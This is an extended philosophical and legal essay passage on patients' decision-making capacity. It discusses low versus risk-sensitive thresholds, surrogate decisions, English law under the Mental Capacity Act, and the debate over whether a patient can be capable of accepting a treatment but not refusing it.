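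One answer, which Lillehammer describes in *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case*, is that a normal adult's capacity for self-governance limits other people's right to interfere. That seems correct, but it leaves open how much capacity a person needs, and why.

A refusal has to be about the choice the patient faces. The woman who expected her gangrenous feet to heal had not chosen death over amputation, so a doctor who let her die could hardly claim to be carrying out her decision. This explains why the law can require only enough ability to answer the question in front of her, without requiring that her answer be good.

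Capable people sometimes misunderstand what they are deciding, too. The Stanford entry describes a patient with capacity who refuses a safe, urgent operation because he has misunderstood a medical fact. The operation would prevent a moderate disability, and nobody has time to convince him of his mistake. Current practice still forbids strapping him to the bed and operating. Yet many people would physically stop a stranger from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if they shared no language in which to warn him, an example Enoch adapts from Mill. Part of the difference is that holding the stranger back until an interpreter arrives is brief and leaves him free to cross afterwards, while surgery can't be undone.

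Groll would add that the misinformed patient has the capacity for sound judgement but fails to use it, whereas Carl lacks that capacity for this decision. Why should a capacity someone isn't using entitle him to make a choice that will harm him? Groll calls this a hard question and leaves it open, because answering it would require an account of what makes autonomy valuable. This is a serious gap, since the purpose of a threshold is to separate Bob from Carl.

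There is a practical reason to protect a misinformed patient's refusal anyway. If doctors could override capable patients whenever they thought the patient had misunderstood, few refusals would be safe, because a refusal that makes no sense to the doctor will often look like a misunderstanding.

### Protection from the assessor

This worry about doctors' power is also a reason to keep the threshold low. The assessor is often the clinician whose advice the patient is refusing. A higher threshold lets that clinician honestly find more patients incapable, and a high enough one could let her take over many of the decisions she dislikes without breaking a rule.

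Suppose 30% of healthy adults would fail a demanding test of reasoning, and doctors test only people who refuse treatment. Doctors could overrule 30 of every 100 refusals and none of the acceptances, even though the people who accepted reasoned no better. The test would be meant to assess how people decide, but only people who refused what their doctors recommended could fail it. If the test were easy enough that only 3% failed, the same bias would affect a tenth as many people.

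The Stanford entry discusses a related idea, non-domination, that nobody should be under another person's arbitrary control. Patients depend heavily on their doctors and know much less than they do. On this view, that gap is a reason for the patient to have a veto, because someone who can't check the doctor's reasoning also can't tell whether the doctor is overruling her for a good reason. Plato saw the same gap as a reason to obey the doctor.

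An opponent could answer that better supervision, such as independent assessors, written reasons and quick appeals, might let a society set a high bar without letting doctors abuse it. The Stanford entry raises the same difficulty for basing consent on non-domination, since doctors who could not mistreat anyone with impunity would still have to let their patients decide.

Independent supervision can't justify a demanding test of capacity at present, because it hardly exists. One clinician's finding usually stands. Even an independent assessor would still have discretion. They can recognise that a patient doesn't know what the operation is for, but there is no agreed standard for how *well* a person should weigh a longer life against a month in hospital, so a demanding test would leave more room for the assessor's own values. Still, this argument depends on how institutions behave. If they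 became very trustworthy, the case for a low bar would rest mainly on the patient's sovereignty.

Even now, some people who cannot really decide will pass a low bar, and nobody will step in to protect them. A low bar also does nothing about pressure from relatives. The philosopher J. David Velleman has argued that the option of euthanasia can expose patients to family pressure to take it, so some would be freer without the option.

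### Equal authority for people of unequal ability

Protecting people from assessors is a reason to keep the bar low, but it doesn't explain why everyone above the bar should have the same authority. Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, bases competence on three capacities: to acquire knowledge, to choose means to one's ends, and to form and revise a life plan. People have these to different degrees, but being further above the threshold doesn't give a person more authority. If Mr Doyle and a retired bowel surgeon both have capacity, the surgeon's refusal of the operation is no more binding than his, even though she understands the operation far better.

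Expertise doesn't give anyone a claim over another person's life. In an example from LSE's *Identity Threat*, Tina is better than Ursula at choosing where to study. Ursula may happily admit this and still resent Tina for steering her choice, because being better informed does not make Tina her moral superior. Walker (2020) similarly argues that the thing to respect in such cases is patients' equal standing as competent members of society. A hospital that gave cleverer patients more authority would deny the others that standing, even if its decisions turned out well. *Paternalistic Discrimination* identifies a wrong of this kind in denying some people the moral power over their own affairs that others have.

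Roberts draws on a distinction between two kinds of respect. Appraisal respect is admiration for doing something well, so it should vary with performance. Recognition respect means giving someone's capacities due weight when deciding how to treat her, whether or not we admire her choices. A doctor can have little appraisal respect for Bob's reasoning and still owe him full recognition respect.

Passing a capacity assessment gives a person a right against interference rather than certifying their skill. Roberts describes Maude, who wants a surgeon to amputate her leg because she believes she would be more comfortable without it. The surgeon postpones the operation while clinicians interview her, and they find her competent. If she were protected only from being blocked permanently, clinicians could keep postponing the operation and retesting her. Roberts therefore argues that competence should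 also protect her from temporary delay and further checking. An airline, by contrast, can fairly retest a pilot every year because her passengers depend on her skill.

The right not to be checked again cannot be absolute, because capacity changes. A doctor has good reason to reassess a patient who passes on Monday and is delirious on Tuesday, but hoping for a different answer does not by itself justify another assessment.

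Two parts of Roberts's account need care. Maude wants a surgeon to do something to her, and a right against interference doesn't obviously oblige any surgeon to help, so his argument fits refusals of treatment better. He also grants the right to people who *demonstrate* competence. Taken literally, this would leave every untested adult open to checking. The legal presumption of capacity avoids the problem. (Roberts would also raise the threshold with the risk to a person's own plans, a form of the sliding scale.)

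### Deciding for someone else

All three arguments concern decisions about oneself, and they weaken when a person's choice gravely endangers others. They also give little support to someone who decides for another person. Carl's surrogate is not deciding about her own body, so she can't appeal to sovereignty. She may know Carl's values well, but if she doesn't, that is a reason to replace her. And because she holds power over someone who cannot easily resist it, the argument about protection from power supports supervising her.

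Groll thinks the surrogate should still take Carl's wishes seriously, but as part of what is good for him. Forcing the tube on him might cause more suffering than it prevents. Groll also suggests that a person below the threshold may have enough of an idea of how his life should go that getting his own way is good in itself. The surrogate may even refuse the tube entirely because Carl doesn't want it. Unlike Bob, though, she has to ask whether that is best for the patient.

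We can therefore fairly ask more of her than of a patient. Mr Doyle may refuse the operation because his wife died after one and he is afraid. If he lacked capacity and his daughter were deciding, her own fear of hospitals would not be a good enough reason to refuse it. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse blood for himself, but courts will authorise a transfusion that he refuses for his small child.

Doctors who decide for patients need medical skill as well as good intentions, because they are not entitled to make mistakes with someone else's body the way a competent person is with their own. Anyone who oversees an AI system's decisions about other people needs relevant skill for similar reasons.

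Deciding for others can be respectful despite these extra demands. Some disability advocates want to replace surrogates entirely with support for the person's own decisions, because they think a surrogate treats the person as inferior or childlike. *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making and Expressive Respect* argues that for people with lifelong, severe or profound cognitive disabilities, having a surrogate decide is often more respectful.

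## The sliding scale: demanding more when more is at stake

Many writers on capacity think an assessment should become more demanding as the decision becomes more dangerous, an approach they call a sliding scale. A low threshold is easier to accept when a patient is choosing between two skin creams than when Mr Doyle, who has a poor memory and may have contradicted himself about his granddaughter's wedding, turns down an operation that could save his life.

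### Where the idea comes from

Shipsides and colleagues found wide support for sliding scales in American bioethics of the 1980s and 1990s, beginning with the President's Commission in 1982. The Commission thought that anyone assessing capacity has to balance the patient's well-being against her right to decide for herself, and so should consider the likely consequences of her choice. A lower level of ability may be enough when those consequences are minor, and the assessor need not look very hard for it, but the assessor should be surer of the patient's ability when they are serious. A patient might therefore be able to decide about a minor drug but not about the amputation of a gangrenous limb.

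The ethicist James Drane turned this into three tiers in 1985. Schöne-Seifert (2017), in *Patients’ Decision-Making Competence*, sets them out as follows:

- To accept a treatment with small risks and a large benefit, a patient need only be conscious and able to express consent in some way, even implicitly.
- To choose a dangerous treatment that is her only chance of improving or surviving, she must understand her situation and the treatment. She need not be able to judge the options critically against her own values.
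- To refuse a treatment with low risks and a large benefit, she must be reflective and self-critical, and have what Drane called "mature coping devices".

Under Drane's sliding scale, a woman with severe dementia could accept antibiotics for a urinary infection but could not refuse them. The top tier is very demanding because it requires patients to be reflective and self-critical. In the MacArthur study, roughly a third of healthy adults got the lowest rating for comparing treatments, and many of them would hardly meet that standard. They could lose the right to refuse the treatments their doctors most want them to have.

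Buchanan and Brock, who had both worked on the Commission's report, gave the idea its best-known defence in *Deciding for Others* (1986). They argue that if society cared only about free choice, doctors would honour any choice a patient could express. Doctors assess capacity because they also want to protect people whose failing abilities put them in danger. Any threshold is therefore a compromise between autonomy and welfare. Since some choices endanger a patient's welfare much more than others, Buchanan and Brock think the compromise should vary too.

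Grisso and Appelbaum preferred a continuous scale to Drane's tiers. They pictured a balance with a movable fulcrum. As the risks of a choice grow relative to its likely benefits, the fulcrum shifts and the patient needs more ability to tip the balance towards capacity.

### Three things that could rise with risk

Shipsides and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "demanding more". To see how they differ, suppose Mr Doyle refuses both the bowel operation and the surgeon's offer to remove a harmless cyst from his back.

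On a risk-ability scale, the patient needs more ability to make the more dangerous refusal. He can refuse the cyst removal with only a vague understanding, such as "It's a lump and it doesn't bother me." If he refuses the bowel operation, describing a potentially fatal leak as "It might come undone inside" may be too vague. He may also have to explain how choosing the stent fits with wanting to be at the wedding. Even an assessor who knew exactly how much he understood could find that it wasn't enough for him to refuse the operation.

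On a risk-evidence scale, he needs the same level of ability for both decisions, but the assessor has to be surer that he has it when his life is at stake. Two careful raters scored his reasoning differently. The assessor can go by the more generous score when only a cyst is at stake, but he could lose the life-or-death decision because the raters disagreed, even if he has all the ability he needs.

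On a risk-investment scale, higher stakes call for more effort in the assessment, while the required ability and the required proof stay the same. The surgeon might ask only two questions about the cyst. Before accepting his refusal of the bowel operation, she would send an assessor to see him in the morning, when he is fresher, with a card that shows the main facts. The assessor would ask about the wedding and perhaps have a colleague interview him separately. This extra work could lead to a finding that he has capacity or that he lacks it, and the card might well help him pass.

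A rule can combine these scales, as the Commission's did when it linked risk to both the level of ability and the amount of scrutiny. Writers also confuse them. Shipsides and colleagues quote a 2009 study of psychiatric inpatients by Owen and colleagues, who used a scale on which greater risk calls for greater *evidence* of ability, but described it as similar to the English judges' idea that greater risk calls for a greater *level* of competence. The difference matters to a patient, who loses the decision under the level rule because he understands too little, and under the evidence rule because nobody can tell how much he understands.

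### Does danger change what a person can do?

A common objection to the risk-ability scale is that people don't become less able when the stakes go up. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hawkins and Charland imagine a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her chance of failing is the same whether she is at home, where failure means scrambled eggs for breakfast, or at an audition, where it means losing her place at chef school. Supporters of the scale can reply that it is fair to demand better odds when failure has worse consequences. Hawkins and Charland accept, though, that this demand seems to be about protecting people and not about ability as such.

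Schöne-Seifert thinks this protection is a form of hidden paternalism. She agrees that a threshold should be set with the aim of sparing unfit people a responsibility they can't carry and protecting fit people from interference. But once it is set, she wants it to mark who has a legitimate claim to authority, however risky the particular decision is. An assessor who balances autonomy against welfare again for each patient will tend to give welfare extra weight without admitting it. Under a fixed threshold, a doctor who wants to overrule a capable man for his own good has to say so, whereas under a sliding one she can record that he "lacks capacity", which sounds like a fact about his mind even if she mainly means that his choice is too dangerous.

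That seems right about the language of the verdict, but a defender of the sliding scale can point to a practical problem with using a single threshold for every decision. A threshold low enough to let Mr Doyle keep his cyst may also let him refuse a life-saving operation that he barely understands, and raising it enough to prevent that would also take away his final say over the cyst.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because a fixed standard can still be harder to meet for some decisions than for others. Schöne-Seifert discusses a clinical paper's example of a woman with mild dementia who can decide to take antibiotics but can't weigh the many risks and benefits of complex brain surgery. She points out that the example doesn't make clear whether the woman is unable to decide about surgery because the choice is difficult or because it is dangerous. If the reason is difficulty, no sliding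 scale is needed, because the woman has to understand the main facts in both cases and brain surgery has more of them.

A decision's difficulty does not always match its danger. Choosing between four hearing aids is complicated but almost harmless. Refusing a transfusion after a haemorrhage can be fatal, yet the choice may be simple to understand: "Without blood you will die tonight." Suppose a woman understands that sentence, believes it, and explains that her religion forbids her to accept blood. On the risk-ability scale, she may still need some further ability because the outcome is death, but it is hard to name one. Most of us would want to be more certain that she understands, which is a reason to favour the evidence version.

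### Weighing the two mistakes

The evidence version has the clearest logic of the three, and a simple calculation can illustrate it. Let *p* be the probability that a patient who refuses treatment lacks capacity. Her doctors can make two kinds of mistake. If they defer to her and she lacks capacity, they allow a harm of size *H*. If they override her and she has capacity, they do her a wrong of size *A*.

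The expected cost of deferring is *pH*, and the expected cost of overriding is (1 − *p*)*A*. Overriding costs less when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*A*

Adding *pA* to both sides gives *p*(*A* + *H*) > *A*, so the doctors should override when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *H*)

The numbers below are invented. They keep the wrong of overriding a capable patient at 10 and vary the harm of wrongly deferring.

| Harm of wrongly deferring (*H*) | Override if the probability of incapacity exceeds |
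|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 0.2 |
| 90 | 0.1 |

When little is at stake, the doctors should let the patient's decision stand unless they are at least 80% sure that she isn't competent to make it. They need much less certainty to overrule her when the harm is 90, where a probability just over 10% that she isn't competent is enough.

Suppose 100 patients refuse treatment when the harm is 90, as in the last row, and each has a 15% chance of lacking capacity. On average, overriding them all saves 15 people from a harm of 90 each, or 1,350 in total, and wrongs 85 capable people at 10 each, or 850. Under the formula, all 100 should therefore be overruled, including the 85 who are entitled to refuse. Some people who like the sliding scale in the abstract may not like this result.

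The result also depends on keeping *A* fixed while *H* rises, which is often unrealistic. If Mr Doyle has capacity, forcing a bowel operation on him would be far worse than forcing a flu jab on him, because he could die or wake up with a stoma bag he never agreed to. If *A* rises to 90 along with *H*, the cut-off goes back to 0.5. So the calculation supports a low cut-off mainly where the refusal is very dangerous and the treatment is mild, as when a confused patient with sepsis pulls out an antibiotic drip.

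The formula also assumes that the two mistakes can be weighed on one scale. Someone who accepts the sovereignty argument will deny this. She can still use the formula when she is unsure whether a patient is capable, but she will set *A* very high. At *A* = 1,000 and *H* = 90, the cut-off is about 0.92, and the doctors would hardly ever override anyone. Users have to decide for themselves how much weight to give each mistake, and the formula then shows what follows.

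### Who decides what counts as harm

The American legal scholar Elyn Saks criticised the sliding scale in a 1991 article that Shipsides and colleagues discuss at length. A risk-based standard requires someone to judge how bad the outcome would be, and Saks asked, "who is to define harm?" In her view, the scale treats good decisions as inconsequential and bad ones as consequential, then requires more capacity for the bad ones. The assessor ends up judging the patient's values, when the point of recognising capacity was to leave that judgement to the patient.

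The case of C, who refused dialysis because she had lost her "sparkle", shows how much can depend on whose values are used to measure the harm of letting a patient refuse. A doctor who thought her likely recovery a great good might put that harm at 90. C saw little worth in a long life without the things she lived for, so she might have put it at 1. With *A* at 10, doctors using the first figure could overrule her if they thought there was a one in ten chance that she couldn't decide. Doctors using the second would have to leave her alone unless they were more than 90% sure that she couldn't. The two groups could agree completely about how well she understood and reasoned and still reach opposite conclusions.

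One reply is to measure harm by the patient's own values. C's daughters could describe her values, so an assessor could have used C's estimate of the harm instead of the assessor's own. This works for people whose values are steady and well known. It helps less when doctors suspect that an illness has changed what the patient cares about, because they then disagree about which values are hers.

Another reply is that an outcome can be momentous without being bad. A Jehovah's Witness who thinks a transfusion worse than death can agree that death is a large and permanent consequence. A scale based on the size and permanence of the consequences would not require the assessor to say he is wrong. But it would appeal much less to people who want protection from harmful choices. An amputation is permanent too, so a patient who agreed to one would face the same stricter test as a patient who refused.

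In a 2006 paper with Jeste, Saks softened her position and allowed some sensitivity to risk for "extremely consequential" decisions. She still objected that a variable standard makes the evaluator the judge of whether the decision is good. Her concession is reasonable if it covers only a few decisions, but it leaves her own question unanswered for those few, where patients and doctors are most likely to disagree about what counts as harm.

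The objection resembles the argument against outcome tests. Shipsides and colleagues accept that every sliding scale makes the outcome of a decision relevant to the finding about capacity, but they argue that English law allows this because it only forbids finding that someone lacks capacity "merely" because their decision is unwise.

### What English law did with the idea

English judges once endorsed the risk-ability scale. In *Re T* (1992), which concerned a young woman's refusal of a blood transfusion, Lord Donaldson said, "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss made the same point in *Re MB* (1997), where a pregnant woman refused the anaesthetic for a caesarean because she feared needles.

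The Law Commission, whose proposals led to the Mental Capacity Act, was undecided about Lord Donaldson's rule. According to Shipsides and colleagues, it treated the rule as consistent "in broad terms" with its own low standard of understanding in a 1993 consultation paper. In a second paper that year, it doubted that there was such a thing as a "greater capacity", as opposed to an ability to understand more information, or more significant information. The question appeared in neither the Commission's final report in 1995 nor the Act.

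The Commission was more willing to let the standard of proof vary. Some people had asked it to recommend a standard for proving incapacity between the civil and criminal standards. It thought this unnecessary because it understood the civil standard to already require more proof when the consequences were more serious.

Shipsides and colleagues class this as a risk-evidence scale, but taken literally it has the opposite effect from the calculation above. In an English court, the party who disputes a patient's capacity has to prove *incapacity*. Requiring more proof when the consequences are grave would therefore make a dangerous refusal harder to override, whereas the calculation makes it easier. Requiring more evidence when more is at stake can protect a patient's authority or weaken it, depending on whether the evidence has to show that she can decide or that she can't.

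The House of Lords removed this flexibility in *Re B* (2008), where the judges had to decide how strong the proof of danger must be before a child is taken from its parents. Lady Hale held that the standard was the "simple balance of probabilities, neither more nor less", and that it should not change with the seriousness of the allegation or the consequences. Lord Hoffmann said that there is only one civil standard of proof. Since the Mental Capacity Act uses the civil standard, Shipsides and colleagues conclude that a court may not vary the proof of incapacity it requires according to how dangerous the decision is. The Court of Protection has relied on *Re B* in several capacity cases. An English judge must therefore use 0.5 in the formula, whatever the stakes.

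Shipsides and colleagues argue that the Act takes account of risk indirectly, through the information a person has to understand. They imagine two men recovering from head injuries who each want to make a speculative investment, one with a tiny part of his savings and the other with nearly all of them. Under section 3 of the Act, both must understand the reasonably foreseeable consequences. For the first man these are few and simple. The second has to understand what losing the money would do to him, including what care he is likely to need and whether he could still pay for it. The first might therefore have capacity and the second lack it, even if their abilities are identical and the assessor applies the same standard to both.

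This is an elegant reading of the Act, and it removes one worry, since a patient has to understand the consequences of both accepting and refusing, whichever she prefers. But its proponents admit that it tracks risk only where danger and complexity rise together. It therefore requires nothing extra of the woman refusing blood. Anyone who thinks only difficulty should matter will find this correct, but supporters of the sliding scale will see it as a gap.

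They also claim that the Act avoids Saks's question, because the assessor asks whether the patient can understand and weigh the consequences and never has to decide whether they are harmful. This is only partly convincing, because someone still has to choose which consequences are important enough to test. The European clinicians who listed the consequences to test for the new Alzheimer's drugs left out severe bleeding in the brain, which a group with different priorities might have put first.

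### Taking more care

Most assessments never come before a judge, and what counts as a reasonable belief in incapacity under section 5 of the Act depends on the circumstances. Shipsides and colleagues argue that a doctor with a dying patient and little time needs fewer grounds for believing that the patient lacks capacity, but better grounds for not intervening when that would be dangerous.

They present this mainly as a matter of investment, but the first half looks more like the risk-evidence scale under another name. A doctor who acts on thinner evidence because the patient may die has lowered the cut-off, much as she would under the formula, without putting in any extra effort. So doctors may still follow this rule in the emergency department at night, even though a judge may not use it the next morning. That seems hard to avoid when a decision is urgent, and it does least damage if the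 treatment is brief and the patient can be asked again afterwards.

The case for more effort is much stronger when there is time. In *Arskaya v. Ukraine* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered the death of a man who had repeatedly refused life-saving treatment while showing symptoms of a mental disorder. His doctors accepted the refusals without asking whether he could make a rational decision. The court found a breach of the right to life. It held that the doctors should have settled whether his refusals were valid before relying on them, not that they should have forced treatment on him.

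The same duty can apply when a patient agrees. *Traskunova v. Russia* (2022) concerned a woman with a mental illness who died after taking part in the second of two linked clinical trials. Her illness had worsened during the first. The court found no evidence that the doctors had properly assessed her capacity to decide whether to continue when they invited her into the second trial and accepted her consent. A duty to assess capacity only when a patient refuses would not have covered her.

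Even opponents of a standard that rises with risk tend to accept more careful assessment when more is at stake. The bioethicist Cale, whom Shipsides and colleagues quote, rejected such a standard but allowed that risk might be a reason to assess a person more carefully. The Code of Practice to the Mental Capacity Act also advises that an assessment may need professional involvement if the decision is complicated or has serious consequences.

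But extra effort can delay treatment that a patient wants, and Roberts's objection to testing people again and again applies here. Repeated interviews can also make capable patients more likely to lose the decision, depending on how assessors combine the results. Suppose 10% of capable patients wrongly fail each interview, the errors are independent, and a single failure is enough to take the decision away. A capable patient then has a 10% chance of losing it after one interview and about a 27% chance after three (1 − 0.9³), even though the standard hasn't changed. Assessors can avoid this by weighing the interviews together, so that a good explanation on Tuesday can outweigh a muddled one on Monday.

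### What clinicians and lawmakers do

Supporters of the sliding scale often say that it describes what good clinicians already do. Schöne-Seifert has the impression that it is now a standard model in clinical care, perhaps the standard one, but she adds that this is hard to prove, though easy to imagine. Even proof that clinicians use the scale would be unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks they are wrong to use it. Howe (2009), writing for psychiatrists, still treated the choice between a fixed and a sliding standard as an open ethical question.

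Doctors question refusals of treatment more often than acceptances, which could mean that they follow a sliding scale or simply that they want patients to accept treatment. Ordinary ward records can't distinguish between these explanations. To do that, researchers would have to show assessors the same recorded interview and change only what was at stake. If the verdicts changed, risk would be the cause. Even then, a yes-or-no verdict would not show whether the assessors had required more ability from the patient or more certainty about that ability.

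Assisted-dying laws show lawmakers' preferences more clearly, because the outcome is death and the safeguards must be written down. Oregon's Death with Dignity Act, in force since 1997, requires two physicians to confirm that the patient is capable of making and communicating health care decisions. If either suspects that a psychiatric or psychological disorder is impairing the patient's judgement, the patient must first see a psychiatrist or psychologist. The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill for England and Wales, in the form the House of Commons passed in June 2025, kept the Mental Capacity Act's test and added separate assessments by two doctors, a referral to a psychiatrist if either doctor doubted the person's capacity, and a panel made up of a senior lawyer, a psychiatrist and a social worker.

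In both texts, lawmakers kept a general test of capacity and added assessors, which is formally a risk-investment scale. But the applicant has to satisfy every assessor, and each has some freedom to decide how much understanding or weighing is enough. The strictest assessor can therefore block her application, so the extra checks may raise the standard in practice even though the legal test is unchanged.

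## Asymmetry: able to accept a treatment but not to refuse it

On a sliding scale, where riskier choices require more ability, a patient can have the capacity to accept a treatment but not to refuse it. Some supporters of the scale find this odd but accept it, while critics think it shows that the scale makes no sense. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications on capacity and risk and found that writers discussed this asymmetry more than any other argument.

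### One patient, two thresholds

The argument for the asymmetry has five steps:

1. The riskier the option a patient chooses, the more ability she needs to have capacity to choose it.
2. Refusing a safe, life-saving treatment is much riskier than accepting it.
3. Refusing such a treatment therefore requires more ability than accepting it.
4. Some patients have enough ability to accept it but not enough to refuse it.
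5. Those patients have capacity to accept the treatment and lack capacity to refuse it.

In *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, Pugh (2024) gives the example of Joe, who has an early cancer that surgeons can easily reach. The operation is safe and could save his life. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Joe's decisional ability is 55 out of 100. Accepting the operation requires 40, because little can go wrong, and refusing it requires 70, because he may die. Joe therefore has the capacity to consent to the operation but not to refuse it. If he refuses, a surrogate decides for him and will probably say yes.

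Joe will therefore probably have the operation whatever he answers, but his authority to accept it matters if his surrogate might refuse. Suppose his surrogate would be his daughter, who distrusts surgeons. If the threshold were 70 for both answers, she could turn down an operation that Joe wants. The lower threshold for accepting lets him overrule her. If the threshold were 40 for both answers, he could also refuse the operation.

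The asymmetry can also run the other way. If a doctor offered Joe a dangerous experimental drug that was unlikely to help, accepting would be the riskier choice, and he might have capacity only to refuse. But doctors mostly recommend treatments they expect to do more good than harm, so refusing usually has the higher threshold.

### The case against

The philosopher Mark Wicclair raised the asymmetry in the early 1990s as a problem for Brock's defence of the sliding scale. The main difficulty is that accepting and refusing seem to require the same thinking. Pugh quotes Manson, who argues that to decide rationally about a course of action, a person has to understand what follows from taking it and from not taking it. To accept or refuse the operation competently, Joe needs to know that he has cancer, what the surgeon would do, and what will probably happen without it. If he doesn't realise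 that he may die without surgery, he is poorly informed whether he accepts or refuses.

Culver and Gert object that capacity concerns a kind of decision, not a particular answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes their argument that one point of assessing a patient is to let him make "any decisions he wants regarding that kind of treatment". Suppose an assessor sees Joe before he has decided. She knows his score and both thresholds, but she can't tell his surgeon whether he has capacity until he announces his choice. Graber, quoted by Berens and Kim, concludes that in such cases it makes no sense to say that the patient either has or lacks capacity.

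The problem gets worse if Joe agrees to the operation on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, with his memory and reasoning unchanged. He had the capacity to consent on Monday but lacks the capacity to withdraw that consent on Tuesday. Patients can normally call off an operation until the anaesthetic takes effect, and consent would protect them much less if they couldn't.

Cale, who rejected risk-related standards in 1999, called the link between competence and outcomes an "unjustified imposition of normative values". This objection resembles Saks's question about who defines harm, and Joe's case supports it. Joe has the same abilities and information whichever answer he gives. The assessor requires 70 for one answer and 40 for the other only because she thinks the first is much worse for him.

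The omelette example shows that Joe's score, like the cook's skill, stays the same whatever is at stake. According to Pugh, the philosopher Rob Lawlor replies that supporters of the asymmetry can accept this and still say that 55 is enough for one choice but not for the other. That seems right, so the example refutes only the idea that danger changes a person's ability. Supporters still have to explain why danger should change the threshold.

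Pickering, Newton-Howes and Walker (2022), in *Risk-related standards of competence are a nonsense*, describe Lawlor as using two scales, one for the risk of a choice and one for the difficulty of making it. A choice's position on the risk scale is supposed to fix how much competence the patient needs on the difficulty scale, but they argue that there is no rational way to get from one to the other. In Joe's case, someone would have to explain why the danger of refusing calls for a competence score of 70 and not 60 or 90.

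Part of this complaint applies to any threshold. A fixed threshold of 50 needs a justification too, and den Hartogh, another writer in the review, thinks opponents of the sliding scale have not provided one. People also sensibly set limits on one scale according to danger on another. For example, some countries allow bus drivers less alcohol than car drivers because a bus crash can kill more people.

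The comparison with drivers fails in one respect. A sober driver is less likely to crash, but Joe's refusal is just as likely to kill him whether he scores 95 or 55. A supporter can reply that the danger that matters is a *mistaken* refusal, one that doesn't serve Joe's interests even as he sees them, and that abler people make fewer such mistakes. That is a reason to care about his ability, but it doesn't settle whether he should lose the decision if he can already make it for himself and is merely more likely than some other people to get it wrong.

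### The case for

Brock answered that accepting and refusing are separate decisions, because a patient who reaches a different choice must have reasoned differently. Joe's reasons for refusing would certainly differ from his reasons for accepting, but he would be reasoning about the same facts, and the difference in reasons doesn't show that deciding to refuse takes more ability.

Wilks (1997), in *The Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence*, considers a choice between a safe option with a modest benefit and a risky option with a larger one. He argues that recognising that the safe option is good may take much less insight than judging that the risky one is better. Suppose a woman with chest pain can take tablets that give fair relief or have heart surgery that might do more for her. She understands that the tablets will help, but she can't judge whether the surgery would be worth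 its dangers. On Wilks's view, she is competent to accept the tablets but not the surgery.

Many people do choose like this, including the healthy adults in the MacArthur study who hardly compared the treatments. But Wilks's argument assumes that a patient can competently choose an option because it is good, without knowing whether the alternative is better, and informed consent normally covers the alternatives. The argument also depends on the choice being difficult, not on it being dangerous. If the surgery were just as dangerous but obviously better, the woman would need no special insight to choose it. Wilks therefore shows that some choices between two options are asymmetrical, but not that the required ability should rise whenever the risk does.

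Wilks later compared the patient to a moderately reliable acrobat, who is competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net but not without one. Lawlor took his example from a comedy routine in which an inquisitor offers people "cake or death". He suggested that someone might be competent to choose cake but not to choose death.

Pickering and colleagues object that both examples are circular because they make safety part of competence from the start. Pugh agrees and explains that the acrobat is a poor comparison because walking a tightrope competently includes not getting badly hurt, so an acrobat who keeps falling isn't competent. On most current accounts of autonomy, however, a person can decide autonomously and still come to serious harm. For example, a Jehovah's Witness who dies after refusing blood may have made the decision autonomously.

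Lawlor's position is hard to classify. Pugh reads him as defending a higher threshold of ability for riskier choices, while Berens and Kim count him among those who would require only stronger evidence of ability. They also cite his worry that asymmetrical assessments could involve bad faith or deception. For example, Joe's surgeon might ask whether he wants the operation when she already knows she will disregard a refusal. It would be more honest to tell him that someone else would decide.

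In a different reply to Pickering and colleagues, *Capacity and decision making*, Gray (2022) argues that they ignore the person who thinks the patient's decision unwise, and that in health care a patient's decision always affects others. Gray therefore treats autonomy as only one consideration and would balance the patient's experience against the wise use of resources, the effect on public health and the experience of clinicians.

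This reply supports overriding some refusals, but it does not support the claim that the patients lack capacity. If resources and clinicians' experience can outweigh Joe's refusal, they could also outweigh the refusal of a retired surgeon who scores 95. Pickering and colleagues were not persuaded, and responded with *Risk-relativity is still a nonsense* (2022).

English courts can override a 16-year-old's refusal of treatment even if she is competent to consent, so this asymmetry in the law on adolescents does not depend on ability. Skelton, Forsberg and Black, writing about a similar doctrine in several countries, defend some such asymmetries as differences in a young person's power to consent and to refuse. This account does not require claiming that she understands less when she refuses. The same approach would be much harder to defend for Joe, because it would openly give an adult less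 authority to refuse than to agree.

Some of the disagreement is about what "capacity" means. Berens and Kim found 17 publications that treated capacity as depending partly on circumstances outside the patient, such as risk, and 16 of these supported a threshold that varies with risk. None of the nine publications that treated capacity purely as a matter of the patient's abilities supported such a threshold. A writer who uses the first definition can say that Joe "lacks capacity" to refuse and mean that, all things considered, his refusal shouldn't be binding. A writer who uses the second will take this as a false claim about Joe's mental abilities. Defining the term would clear up that misunderstanding, but they would still disagree about whether the surgeon may operate on him.

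### One standard and better evidence

Of the 41 publications in the review, 22 supported a threshold that varies with risk, 12 supported varying only the evidence required, and seven supported neither. Those 12 all date from 1990 or later. DeMarco, one of this group, proposed in 2002 that the standard of competence should stay fixed, but that riskier choices should require clearer evidence that the patient meets it.

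Even if the standard is 50 for both answers, Joe might still be able to accept the operation but not refuse it. Suppose the assessor thinks it 70% likely that he meets the standard, and she needs to be only 50% sure before honouring a yes but 90% sure before honouring a no. The asymmetry is then in the proof she requires rather than the ability he needs. An English court would not allow this, because it applies the same standard of proof whatever the stakes.

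The move still makes a difference to Joe. If refusing requires a score of 70, a second interview that confirms his score of 55 doesn't help him. But if refusing requires 90% certainty that he reaches 50, a second interview may provide that certainty and let him regain the decision by showing what he can already do.

Wilks doubted that the distinction between standard and evidence matters much. He argued that a teacher who sets an easier exam is lowering the standard, not just checking less carefully whether students meet it. Pugh replies that some students who pass an easy exam still haven't learned the material. He also asks us to suppose that people become infectious at a viral load of 100, but the only available test detects anyone above 50. Quarantining everyone who tests positive would confine some harmless people. If the virus then mutated so that people became infectious at 50, the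 same people would test positive, but all of them would be infectious. That changes whether the quarantine is fair, so its fairness must depend on who is infectious as well as who tests positive.

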